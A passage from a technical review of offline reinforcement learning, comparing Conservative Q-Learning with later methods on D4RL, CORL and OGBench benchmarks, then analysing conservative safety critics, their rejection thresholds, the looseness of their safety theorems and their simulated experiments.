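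With 10% of the data, CQL's advantage shrank, and it lost narrowly to REM on Seaquest and to QR-DQN on Asterix. When the agents learned from the first 20% of the DQN agent's experience, CQL generally did about as well as the other methods or better. Pessimism helped most when data were scarcest, as one would expect if it works by suppressing errors about actions with little evidence.

### Were the values really too low?

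Kumar and colleagues also tested whether CQL works for the reason its theory gives, since good scores alone don't show this. From the average value each trained Q-function predicted for its policy over the states in the dataset, they subtracted the discounted return the policy actually earned. A negative difference means the prediction was too low.

| Dataset | CQL(H) | Pointwise CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
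|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | −7.5 | −157 | +4.3 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |
| hopper-mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | +1,399 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| hopper-medium-expert | −43.2 | −151 | +65.9 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |

Pointwise CQL is the simpler version, which does not raise the values of recorded actions. The last two columns show ensembles, a common remedy for overestimation that trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate. An expert Hopper policy earns about 3.2 points per step, for a discounted return of roughly 320 when γ is 0.99. On that scale, an error of 7.5 is small and an error of 157 is very large, while the ensembles' values bore no relation to actual returns.

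Consistent with the theory, both versions of CQL predicted values below the true return, and CQL(H) came closer to it. However, all three datasets are for the same robot, and the test checks only an average over states. BEAR's prediction on hopper-medium was closer to the true return than CQL's, though it was too high. CQL scored only 58 on hopper-medium, so a nearly accurate value doesn't mean that the policy is good.

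Kumar and colleagues also checked during training whether the Q-function valued unfamiliar actions above recorded ones. At each recorded state, they took the highest value among randomly sampled actions and subtracted the value of the recorded action. The difference generally stayed negative for CQL, but for BEAR on expert data it was positive and kept growing, and BEAR's performance eventually collapsed. BEAR keeps its policy near the data, but that restriction had not corrected the Q-function itself.

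### Simpler rivals

A much simpler method soon challenged CQL's lead. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced TD3+BC, which leaves the Q-function's training alone and adds one imitation term to TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The actor maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) − β · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and β sets the strength of the imitation. This single change was enough to match the best offline methods of the time on D4RL.

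Implicit Q-learning (IQL), also from 2021, trains its Q-function without evaluating any action outside the data. Its backup uses an estimate of the value of the better recorded actions in a state. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. Both methods keep the choice of action close to the data without an explicit penalty on Q-values.

These methods' scores are hard to compare with the 2020 scores because the datasets changed. Kumar and colleagues used the first release of D4RL ("v0"), while most later work on walking and running robots uses "v2". Plain imitation scored 6.6 on walker2d-medium in the 2020 paper and 70.9 in the table by Kim and Oh. Imitation has no Q-function to improve, so most of this jump probably reflects new data or a better training setup. CQL's score on hopper-mixed, which has since been renamed, rose from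 48.6 to 88.7.

Some of CQL's original margin may also have come from its larger networks. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that CQL used three hidden layers, while soft actor-critic and TD3 use two by default. They describe depth as one of several seemingly minor choices that can affect results as much as a method's main idea.

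They built ReBRAC to test such choices. It is TD3+BC with deeper networks, larger batches on some tasks, normalization between the critic's layers, a higher γ for mazes and a second penalty. This penalty lowers the backup's value when the policy's next action differs from the recorded one. So ReBRAC is also pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, but it measures unfamiliarity by the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

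The paper tuned TD3+BC and IQL as extensively as ReBRAC and tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. Over 18 datasets for walking and running robots, TD3+BC averaged 70.3, IQL 72.9, CQL 73.6 and ReBRAC 81.2. In AntMaze, TD3+BC averaged 28.7, IQL 58.3, CQL 50.6 and ReBRAC 76.8.

CQL was the only one of these four methods that Tarasov and colleagues neither tuned nor reran. They credit its AntMaze scores to a 2022 paper, but the six numbers are exactly those that Kumar and colleagues published in 2020. CQL therefore performed comparably to freshly tuned methods on the robot tasks, and its lower scores in the mazes could partly reflect its own lack of fresh tuning.

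CQL did worse on a version of D4RL that gives the agent camera images. For a walking robot with medium data, it scored 14.8, compared with 40.9 for imitation and 52.5 for ReBRAC. On mixed data it scored 11.4, also below imitation's 16.5, although its scores varied a lot between seeds.

### What happened when others ran CQL

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reimplemented ten offline methods in *CORL*, an open-source library that keeps each algorithm in a single file so that readers can see details that affect performance. They ran the methods on newer D4RL datasets. The averages below are for the final policy over four seeds.

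| Tasks (number of datasets) | Imitation | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (9) | 50.4 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 89.7 |
| AntMaze (6) | 17.2 | 19.3 | 57.2 | 50.7 | 78.4 |
| Maze2d, a rolling ball (3) | 1.1 | 62.0 | 46.2 | 33.7 | 96.8 |
| Adroit hand (12) | 48.2 | 10.4 | 53.4 | 1.5 | 59.4 |
| All datasets (30) | 38.0 | 37.2 | 61.9 | 37.6 | 76.0 |

CQL's AntMaze result held up in a later test with separate code and newer data. CQL reached the goal in about 66% of attempts in the medium mazes and 21% in the large ones, slightly more than in 2020, while imitation and TD3+BC almost never did. CQL was early to solve these tasks but is no longer the best at them, since IQL and ReBRAC did better in the large mazes.

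Later results support the claim about combined data, but less strongly. On the three medium-replay datasets, CQL averaged 71, compared with 29 for imitation. CORL also includes a baseline that the 2020 paper lacked, which imitates only the 10% of recorded episodes with the highest returns. On medium-expert data, this baseline averaged 103 and CQL 101, so discarding the worse episodes was enough there. On medium-replay data, the baseline averaged only 49, which suggests that learning values helps when good behaviour is scattered across many mediocre episodes. None of these later comparisons includes the random-expert datasets, where CQL's lead had been largest.

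Overall, CQL scored no better than imitation because it failed on almost all the Adroit hand datasets, even those with expert data. On the other 18 datasets, CQL averaged about 62 and imitation about 31. CQL scored −1.4 on Adroit's pen-expert dataset, although the ReBRAC paper reprints a score of 107 for CQL on the same task from earlier work. Such a gap is hard to attribute to the method's basic idea. Tarasov and colleagues report that settings from one programming framework sometimes failed in another, as with CQL on Adroit, which made a further search for settings necessary.

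They call CQL "extremely sensitive" to such choices and report that the settings published in 2020 performed worse than claimed on most tasks. CQL needed a critic with five hidden layers on AntMaze, but this made results worse on other tasks. Such sensitivity is a particular problem in offline learning, where a designer can't compare settings by running the resulting policies.

Deciding when to stop training poses the same problem. In Maze2d, CQL's final policies averaged 34, but its best policies during training averaged 126, and an offline learner can't identify those without live trials. TD3+BC had a similar gap, 62 against 149, so the problem isn't specific to CQL. Kumar and colleagues had already listed a reliable stopping rule as an open problem.

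Ensembles, whose value estimates had been far off in 2020, did better on some tasks in CORL. It tested two later methods, SAC-N and EDAC, which both use the lowest of several estimates. SAC-N relies on the number of networks, while EDAC also trains them to differ from one another. EDAC averaged 92.9 on the nine walking and running datasets, the highest of any method tested, but both methods scored zero in AntMaze and did poorly on Adroit. The 2020 measurements therefore showed that ordinary small ensembles fail offline, but did not rule out better-designed ones.

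### CQL in the tables of 2025 and 2026

CQL is still a standard point of comparison on D4RL. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a method that adds queries about which actions are preferable. Kim and Oh compare CQL with seven other methods and their own Conservative Peng's Q(λ) (CPQL), which extends CQL's backups over several recorded steps.

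| Average score in Kim and Oh | Imitation | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (15 datasets) | 49.6 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 83.5 |
| AntMaze (6) | 20.0 | 27.3 | 50.6 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| Adroit hand (8) | 11.7 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 20.8 |

On the robots, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL are nearly tied, well behind CPQL. But CQL's AntMaze and Adroit scores are again the ones from 2020, and its robot scores come from another earlier paper. For CPQL, Kim and Oh searched 56 combinations of two settings and list a separate choice for each dataset. The difference between the CQL and CPQL scores therefore combines the effects of the new backup and of tuning.

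Another comparison in the same paper suggests how much the reused scores matter. CQL takes about 3.2 times as long per training step as IQL, so Kim and Oh ran CQL themselves for 320,000 steps to compare it with a million steps of IQL. This shorter run beat the reused CQL score in their main table on 9 of the 12 datasets. Its total was 728, compared with 709 for the reused scores and 719 for IQL. The order of CQL and IQL depends on which CQL scores are used, so these datasets can't settle which is better. CPQL still led clearly in the short comparison, with a total of 855 after 300,000 steps, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain its advantage.

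Many researchers have also moved to harder tasks. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024, meaning good methods score too similarly for the tasks to distinguish them. The paper instead uses OGBench, a newer suite in which simulated robots walk through larger mazes, dribble a ball, move cubes and solve puzzles. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) uses a version with 55 tasks, five of them with camera images, and scores agents by the percentage of episodes in which they reach the goal.

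CQL has largely dropped out of these comparisons. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ten earlier methods on the 55 tasks, including IQL and ReBRAC but not CQL. On five tasks with a single cube, imitation averaged 5%, IQL 83%, ReBRAC 91% and the paper's own method 99%. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods, again including IQL but not CQL. On a large point maze, IQL succeeded 34% of the time and plain imitation 25%. Older methods can therefore still do well on some OGBench tasks and badly on others. These results don't show whether a carefully tuned CQL would do well or badly.

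### Is the value function the main problem?

CQL is based on the assumption that wrong values for unfamiliar actions are the main obstacle to offline learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), including CQL's first author, Aviral Kumar, tested this assumption in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They separated three possible causes of poor performance: inaccurate values, a poor method for turning values into a policy, and a policy that behaves badly in states missing from the data.

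How a method turned values into a policy often mattered more than how it learned them. Weighted imitation, which IQL uses, did not fully use the learned values. An actor that directly maximized the Q-value, with an added imitation term as in TD3+BC, often did much better with the same value function. This may help explain why TD3+BC competed with CQL on many datasets despite its standard Q-function.

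Park and colleagues also found that policies often failed because they reached states outside the data, even when they chose well in recorded states. CQL's penalty applies only at recorded states, so it does little to prevent this. Wider data coverage helped, even when the recorded behaviour was worse. Value errors still matter, but the study suggests that better pessimism alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

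CQL has also worked outside simulation. In *Pre-Training for Robots*, Kumar, Singh, Ebert and colleagues (2022) used it to control a real WidowX robot arm. They first trained on existing recordings of robots doing many tasks in toy kitchens, then continued training with as few as ten demonstrations of a new task. The robot learned new tasks in a new setting, and the method outperformed the alternatives they tried. CQL needed several design changes before this worked, which is consistent with the sensitivity others found in simulation.

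## How a conservative safety critic filters risky actions

Conservative safety critics (CSC) apply CQL's penalty, with its sign reversed, to an agent that is still exploring. Alongside its estimate of reward, the agent learns a safety critic, Q_C(s, a), which estimates the probability that taking action a in state s will lead to failure later in the episode. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, the agent rejects proposed actions whose estimated risk is too high. When it later updates its policy, it also counts the estimated risk of each action against the reward.

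### Training the critic to overestimate danger

As with reward, a Bellman backup carries the failure signal c (1 at a failure, 0 otherwise) back to earlier actions. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe learning methods in simulated driving, gives the backup for a closely related critic:

backup = c + (1 − c) · γ · E_{a′∼π}[Q_C(s′, a′)]

A failure has a value of 1 and no later values are added to it, so the backup can't rise above 1 if the estimates stay between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an action that is certain to cause immediate failure has a value of 0.99, and an action with a 10% chance of immediate failure and no later risk has a value of 0.099.

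Because of the discount, Q_C is only roughly a probability. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps counts as 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A lower discount factor gives distant failures much less weight. SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) is a related method whose critic has no penalty. According to *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), it used γ = 0.7. At that setting, a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as less than 0.03.

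To push the estimates towards danger, CSC trains the critic to minimize

α · ( E_{a∼D}[Q_C(s, a)] − E_{a∼π}[Q_C(s, a)] ) + ½ · E[(Q_C(s, a) − backup)²]

D is the agent's store of past experience and π is its current policy. The first term lowers the estimated risk of actions in the store, and the second raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy now proposes. If a table holds the values, the solution is the one for CQL with the sign of α changed:

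Q_C(s, a) = backup + α · ( π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Here π_β is the mixture of the agent's own earlier policies.

Suppose actions A and B both have a true risk of 0.02. A makes up 90% of the stored data and B makes up 10%, while the current policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.01, A's estimated risk is 0.02 + 0.01 × (0.5/0.9 − 1), or about 0.016, and B's is 0.02 + 0.01 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.06. The policy's average estimated risk is about 0.038, which is above the true 0.02, but the estimate for A is too low. As with CQL, the penalty makes the average conservative but not every individual estimate. This matters more here than in offline learning because the agent compares each action's estimate, rather than the average, with the threshold.

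The understatement can be large. With α set to 0.5, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' work, A in the example would have a risk of −0.20 and B a risk of 2.02, neither of which is a possible probability. In practice the current policy usually resembles the recent ones, so the ratios stay closer to 1 and the adjustments are smaller. But if an action makes up 20% of the stored data and the agent has largely learned to avoid it, so that the policy now proposes it only 2% of the time, the tabular formula lowers its estimated risk by 0.45. A real risk of 0.4 would then come out as −0.05, effectively no risk. A neural network won't follow the table exactly, but the objective pushes its estimates in this direction.

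### Accepting or rejecting an action

At each step, the agent samples an action from its policy and looks up the action's estimated risk, Q_C(s, a). If the risk is at most the rejection threshold ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If all 100 candidates exceed ε, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

Filtering works well when the critic is accurate and the policy proposes at least a few safe actions. If 5% of the policy's proposals pass, the agent has a 99.4% chance of finding an acceptable one within 100 tries. If 1% pass, the chance is 63%, and the agent falls back on the least risky candidate the rest of the time.

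The filter can change the agent's behaviour much more than a small policy update does. If the policy proposes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but only B passes the filter, the agent will take B almost every time, although the policy has not changed.

Choosing ε by hand is difficult. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* tested SQRL's critic on a double integrator, a simple model of an object that a force pushes along a line. The critic largely identified the correct safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. CSC instead computes the threshold from the failure limit χ and the agent's recent record:

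ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − V̂_C)

V̂_C is the share of episodes that ended in failure during the last epoch, which is one round of collecting experience and updating the policy. (The limit χ has nothing to do with the χ² divergence in CQL's bounds.) With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Failure rate in the last epoch | Threshold ε | Which actions pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | Estimated risk up to 0.05% |
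| 0.02 | 0.0003 | Estimated risk up to 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 0 | Only an estimated risk of exactly zero |
| 0.10 | −0.0005 | None |

In the first epoch, there is no earlier failure rate, and ε is 0. If failures then exceed the limit, ε becomes negative and no probability can be low enough to pass. The agent still takes the least risky of its 100 candidates, but the threshold no longer has any effect. The filter works as intended only when the agent is failing less often than the limit allows.

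The threshold ε also depends on a noisy measurement. Suppose an epoch has 20 episodes and the policy's true failure rate is 5%. In about 36% of epochs, the agent will see no failures and ε will take its highest value. One failure sets ε to 0, and two make it negative.

### Why the threshold is so strict

The factor 1 − γ comes from the safety proof. With γ = 0.99, the discounted length of an episode is about 100 steps, so an extra risk of 0.0003 at every step adds up to about 0.03, the difference between the limit of 0.05 and the observed rate of 0.02.

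The proof applies this allowance, ε, to an action's advantage A_C(s, a), which is the action's risk minus the policy's average risk in the same state. The filter instead applies it to Q_C, the total risk of everything that follows the action. Since the average risk can't be negative, an action whose total risk is below ε also has an advantage below ε. The filter is therefore strict enough for this step of the proof, but far stricter than necessary.

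If a policy fails in 2% of episodes and discounting is ignored, the average value of Q_C over its first actions is 0.02, 67 times the threshold of 0.0003. The filter would therefore reject an action with a risk of 0.0202, even though that action is only 0.0002 worse than average and would pass if the filter tested its advantage instead. Discounting helps only a little, because a 2% chance of failure falls below 0.0003 only if the failure is at least 418 steps away, and the paper's episodes last 500 steps.

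With an accurate critic, an agent that meets its failure limit would thus reject many ordinary actions. The understatement described earlier might lead it to accept some of them. In other cases the agent would fall back on its least risky candidate, so a good part of the protection probably comes from this fallback rather than the threshold.

### Counting risk against reward

The filter affects only which actions the agent takes. CSC also updates the policy to propose fewer dangerous actions. The update seeks the policy with the highest expected reward whose failure probability is at most χ and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most δ.

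A Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that acts as a price on risk, handles the first condition. The update replaces each action's reward advantage A_R with

A_R(s, a) − λ/(1 − γ) · Â_C(s, a)

where Â_C is the advantage in risk that the conservative critic estimates. Suppose a faster gait earns a walking robot 2 points more than its average action, but has an estimated risk 0.03 higher. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the extra risk costs 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 points, so the faster gait still comes out ahead and the update makes it more likely. With λ = 1, the risk costs 3 points and the update makes the faster gait less likely.

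λ should rise when estimated failures exceed the limit and fall towards zero when they are below it. This avoids having to guess a fixed penalty, the difficulty that Achiam and colleagues demonstrated. (The appendix to the CSC paper prints the update of λ with the opposite sign, which would make risk cheaper as failures increased.)

For the second condition, the program computes a step that should bring the KL divergence just up to δ, then measures the actual divergence. If the divergence exceeds δ, the program tries up to 20 shorter steps and discards the update if none of them meets the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set δ to 0.01.

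CSC shares most of this with constrained policy optimization (CPO). At each update, CPO makes a linear approximation of the failure constraint around the current policy and solves the simplified problem exactly. CSC adjusts λ gradually and estimates risk with the conservative critic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that avoiding the linear approximation lets CSC learn from a binary failure signal, while CPO assumes a continuous cost.

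### A bound on the probability of failure

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove three theorems about the method. Theorem 1 bounds the failure probability V_C of each new policy. With probability at least 1 − ω,

V_C(new policy) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more episodes. Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's average advantage in risk. ε_C is the largest average advantage in risk, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state.

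The proof starts from the result behind CPO's guarantee:

V_C(new) ≤ V_C(old) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

E[A_C] is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visited. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting somewhat different states.

The filter supplies the next step. Every accepted action satisfies Q_C ≤ (1 − γ)(χ − V̂_C), and its advantage is no larger than its Q_C. Averaging the advantages, dividing by 1 − γ and adding V̂_C gives

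V̂_C + E[Â_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ χ

This inequality contains two estimates. The measured failure rate V̂_C may be too low by ζ, which adds ζ to the bound. The estimated advantage is too high by Δ, so correcting it subtracts Δ/(1 − γ). Together, these corrections give Theorem 1. Overestimating danger helps the proof by creating a margin that can absorb the other errors.

The proof step involving the filter has a weakness. The agent checked the actions it took under the old policy, but the inequality averages over actions the new policy would choose. The proof also treats the policy and the filtered policy as the same. The KL limit keeps successive policies close before filtering, but a filter can turn one distribution into a very different one, as the example with A and B shows. If a small change in the critic moves A below the threshold, the agent's behaviour can change abruptly after a tiny policy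 update.

### Putting the paper's settings into the bound

To conclude that the failure probability is at most χ, one needs Δ to be large enough to cancel the other errors. The settings in the paper make it possible to check whether it can be. They are γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the bound ε_C ≤ 2, because the new policy isn't known before the update. The last term of Theorem 1 is then

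√0.02 × 0.99 × 2/0.01² ≈ 2,800

A bound of 2,800 on a probability gives no information. Cancelling it requires Δ/(1 − γ) to be at least 2,800, so Δ must be at least 28. But Q_C can't exceed 1, so it can't overestimate an action's risk by 28. At these settings, the condition that would guarantee a failure probability below χ can't be met.

The guarantee still fails with a more careful estimate of ε_C. Since all risks lie between 0 and 1, ε_C is at most 1, which reduces the last term to 1,400 and the required Δ to 14. If the KL limit also held in every state, not just on average, the two policies could differ by at most 0.071 in total variation, and ε_C could be no larger than that. The last term would then fall to about 99 and the required Δ to 0.99. But the same limit on total variation would keep the new policy's average advantage between −0.071 and 0.071, both in truth and in the critic's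 estimate, so Δ could be at most 0.14.

The required penalty weight α is just as far from the one in the paper. The appendix gives a formula for the minimum α that would make Δ large enough, which divides by the χ² divergence between successive policies. For small policy changes, this divergence is about twice the KL divergence, or 0.02 when the KL divergence is 0.01. Even without sampling error, α would have to be about 28/0.02 = 1,400. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5. In the tabular formula, α = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02 raise the policy's average estimated risk by only 0.01 at each step.

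Lowering the KL limit δ or the discount factor γ could also make the last term smaller. If Δ were 0.01 and ε_C were 2, δ would have to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ for the terms to cancel, nearly eight million times smaller than the paper's value. Learning would then be extremely slow, and such small policy changes would probably not produce even a Δ of 0.01. With SQRL's γ = 0.7, the last term would be about 2.2, which is much smaller but still above 1, so it would be useless as a bound on a probability. Failures more than a few steps away would also have little effect on the critic's estimates.

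The problem comes from the earlier theory that CSC builds on. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that meets the constraint exactly, with a penalty inside the constraint for moving away from the old policy. They note that this penalty is "quite steep" when γ is close to 1, so the policy could take only small steps. They replaced it with a KL limit and accepted that the cost might exceed its limit by the last term in the bound. CSC makes the same replacement. Its appendix calls the divergence penalty redundant once there is a KL limit, but removing the penalty leaves the last term for Δ to cancel.

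The theorem therefore can't be the reason for trusting CSC at these settings. This doesn't mean that CSC is dangerous, since the last term describes a worst case, and CPO worked well in simulation despite an equally loose guarantee. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, states that the method "ensures provably safe policy improvement at each iteration", which is too strong. The abstract on the conference's website similarly states that the constraints "are satisfied with high probability during training". A version of the paper's own abstract more cautiously states that they "are likely to be satisfied".

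### The speed of learning and the total number of failures

Theorem 2 concerns how much the safety constraint slows learning. After T policy updates with learning rate η, the gap between the best expected reward and the policy's expected reward is at most

log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K · Σλ/(ηT)

where |A| is the number of actions, Σλ adds up the multiplier over all updates, and

K = (1 − χ) + (1 − 2Δ/(1 − γ)) + 2ζ

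The first two terms come from earlier theory on learning without constraints and shrink in proportion to 1/T. The second is 10,000/T when γ = 0.99. The constraint adds the third term. Since K contains 1 − χ, Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that a stricter limit slows learning.

That conclusion is reasonable, but K is weak evidence for it. One line earlier, the proof has 2χ, which shrinks as the limit gets stricter. The proof then replaces 2χ with the larger 2 − χ, which grows as the limit gets stricter. With χ = 0.05, the replacement turns 0.10 into 1.95. A strict limit can still slow learning by raising λ, which gives risk more weight and reward less in the update.

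The claim that the third term stays small depends on λ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that λ always decreases during training, so its sum is bounded. But λ should rise whenever the agent exceeds the failure limit, and even a multiplier that always decreases can have an unbounded sum. If λ falls from 1 towards 0.5, for example, each update adds at least 0.5 to the sum, so the average Σλ/T never drops below 0.5. When K is positive, the bound then allows a permanent gap between the agent and the best policy. The third term vanishes only if the average of λ goes to zero, which would happen if the agent eventually met the limit easily without any penalty on risk.

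Theorem 2 also assumes a finite number of actions, but the simulated robots in the paper's tests have continuous action spaces. If Δ were as large as Theorem 1 requires, K would be negative. According to the appendix, this happens at any δ above about 10⁻⁸ when γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05. The bound would then suggest that the constraint speeds up learning, which is another sign that such a large Δ isn't realistic.

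Under a fixed limit of 0.05, an agent may fail 500 times in 10,000 episodes and 5,000 times in 100,000. Theorem 3 shows that the total number of failures can grow sublinearly (more slowly than the length of training) if the designer tightens the limit on a suitable schedule. For example, with a limit of 1/√t in episode t, the expected total after T episodes is at most 2√T, which is 200 for 10,000 episodes and about 632 for 100,000.

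This argument holds only if every policy meets the limit that applies at the time, so it depends on Theorem 1. The last term of Theorem 1's bound doesn't shrink as the designer tightens the limit. At the paper's settings, Theorem 3 therefore gives no usable bound on the number of failures either.

### When no action passes

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the agent takes only actions that pass the filter, and the fallback breaks this assumption. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the fallback violates the safety guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, but they report that the guarantee holds for most of training. The agent most needs protection early in training, because its policy is also at its worst then.

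The fallback was added because the strict version of the algorithm can stall. If the critic rates every action as too dangerous, the agent keeps sampling and never acts. A very large α would cause this by raising the estimates so much that no action passes, which the appendix describes as "infinite wall clock time". The theorem's condition, however, requires an α in the thousands, and the appendix warns that an α far above that level would leave no practical algorithm. With Q_C limited to 1 and a threshold of at most 0.0005, the agent would probably stall long before α reached the required level.

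The least risky candidate may still be unsafe, because all 100 candidates come from the same policy, which the agent trains mainly to earn reward. If a robot is running towards a ledge and its policy proposes only slightly different ways of running, the fallback picks one of them, even though braking would be safer.

Taking the lowest of 100 estimates also reintroduces the selection error that makes ordinary Q-learning too optimistic. Suppose all the candidates have the same true risk and the critic's errors are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01. The lowest estimate will then be about 0.0098 too low on average, by the formula of van Hasselt and colleagues. The fallback tends to pick the action whose risk the critic underestimates most. The conservative penalty counters this when it raises the estimates of unfamiliar actions, but it lowers the estimates of familiar ones, as with action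 A.

Recovery RL also uses a safety critic but has a different fallback. *SafeRL-Kit* describes a second policy trained only to reduce estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose risk exceeds ε, this recovery policy takes over for that step. It can brake even if the task policy would never propose braking. The version in *SafeRL-Kit* also has a warm-up period in which the critic learns but does not yet control actions. This avoids relying on an untrained critic, but the agent has no protection during the warm-up and may fail more often.

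CSC combines danger and lack of experience in a single number, so it treats dangerous and unfamiliar actions alike. In the earlier example, an estimate of 0.06 could mean that an action fails 6% of the time, or that it fails 2% of the time and the agent has rarely tried it. *SEVI* (2026) uses a critic that outputs both a predicted risk and a measure of its own uncertainty. It uses both to decide whether a recovery policy, trained offline, should replace the proposed action. With separate estimates, an agent could avoid actions with a high predicted risk and still test unfamiliar ones where a mistake would do little harm.

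## Tests of safety critics, and cases where they were too cautious

CSC's theorems give no usable bound at the paper's settings, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, each with its own kind of catastrophic failure.

| Task | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| A point moves through a maze with traps | Spending 25 steps of an episode inside traps |
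| A car drives through a similar maze | The same |
| A robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | The block topples |
| A robot arm pushes a block to a goal | The block's centre leaves a marked rectangle |
| Laikago, a four-legged robot, walks as fast as it can | The robot falls |

Each episode lasted up to 500 steps, and they ran each agent with four random seeds.

### Fewer failures while learning

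The experiments compared CSC with four other methods. The first was TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each policy update and does not account for safety. The second was TRPO with 10 points subtracted from the reward at each failure. The third was constrained policy optimization (CPO). The fourth, Q-ensembles, adapted the critic from *Leave no Trace*. It used uncertainty estimates from 20 trained critics in place of CSC's conservative penalty.

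CSC failed less often than all the methods it was compared with, and its failure rate was up to 50% below that of earlier safe exploration methods. Its reward was about as high as theirs or higher, even compared with the algorithm that ignored safety. CPO and Q-ensembles also came close to zero failures eventually, but CSC did so much earlier in training.

The 50% is a best case, and the paper presents the comparison as learning curves without a table of failure counts. One caption gives the failure limit χ as 0.03, while the caption of another figure that seems to show the same comparison gives 0.05. The comparison uses four seeds, which is few for measuring rare events.

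In the walking task, every agent started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing still, because learning to walk from nothing was too hard. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that CSC will fail without such help when the agent starts out unstable. This makes sense, since the filter can't prevent a fall if every action the policy proposes leads to one.

### What the failure limit and the penalty changed

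Bharadhwaj and colleagues also varied the safety limit χ. A stricter limit led to fewer failures per episode in every task, but the reward rose more slowly. This trade-off is expected, and it is better evidence that safety slows learning than the constant K in Theorem 2.

Even with χ = 0, the agents failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors early in training. They report that failure rates fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, which can mean up to 250,000 steps of experience. That much experience is easy to collect in simulation, but a real robot could break many times in the process.

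Setting χ = 0 is also an odd way to test the filter, because the threshold ε can then never be above zero. Unless the critic outputs a risk of zero or less, the agent falls back on the least risky of its 100 candidates.

CSC may behave this way most of the time anyway. In the paper's pseudocode, the agent takes the first action that passes the filter. But according to one passage in the main text, the practical version draws 100 candidates and takes the least risky of those that pass, or the least risky of all if none pass. In either case, that is the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. If the program worked like this, the threshold never changed which action the agent took, and χ affected the results only through λ, the weight on risk in the policy update.

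This would help explain why an α of 0.05, 0.5 or 5 gave nearly the same performance. In the tabular formula, with a divergence of 0.02 between successive policies, these values raise the average estimated risk by 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per step. Over a discounted episode of 100 steps, that adds up to 0.1, 1 and 10, although Q_C can't exceed 1. An agent that compared these estimates with a fixed threshold should have behaved very differently at the two extremes. But if the agent only picks the action with the lowest of 100 estimates, a penalty that raises them all by a similar amount doesn't change its choice. The neural network may also have responded to the penalty much more weakly than a table would.

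In either case, the experiments don't show that pessimism caused the low failure rates. Setting α to 0 would test this by leaving an ordinary safety critic with the same filter and policy update, but the paper doesn't include that test. Q-ensembles is the closest comparison, but it replaces the penalty with another way of handling uncertainty, so it can't show what happens without either.

Two further experiments used the car task. In one, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 records to each agent's stored experience before training, each labelled to show whether the car was inside a trap. All the methods then failed less often, and CSC improved the most, which the paper attributes to the conservative penalty's strength with offline data. The labels also gave the agents more information than usual. An agent normally learns nothing about a trap until its 25th step inside one, but the labels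 mark even the first step as unsafe. In the other experiment, the agent received a penalty at every step inside a trap, which makes the problem easier. CSC again had the fewest failures.

### A check against exact answers

In most tasks the true risk of each action is unknown, so the only way to judge a safety critic is by how often the agent fails. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* used two problems simple enough to have exact answers. One is the double integrator, a particle on a line that must stay between −1 and 1 and can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1. The other is Dubins' car, which moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must reach a circle around the origin.

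Safety in the double integrator depends on speed as well as position. A particle moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. At position 0.5, the edge is 0.5 away. A particle moving at 0.8 needs 0.32 to stop, so it is safe, but at 1.2 it needs 0.72 and can't stop in time. A good critic should tell the two cases apart well before the particle reaches the edge.

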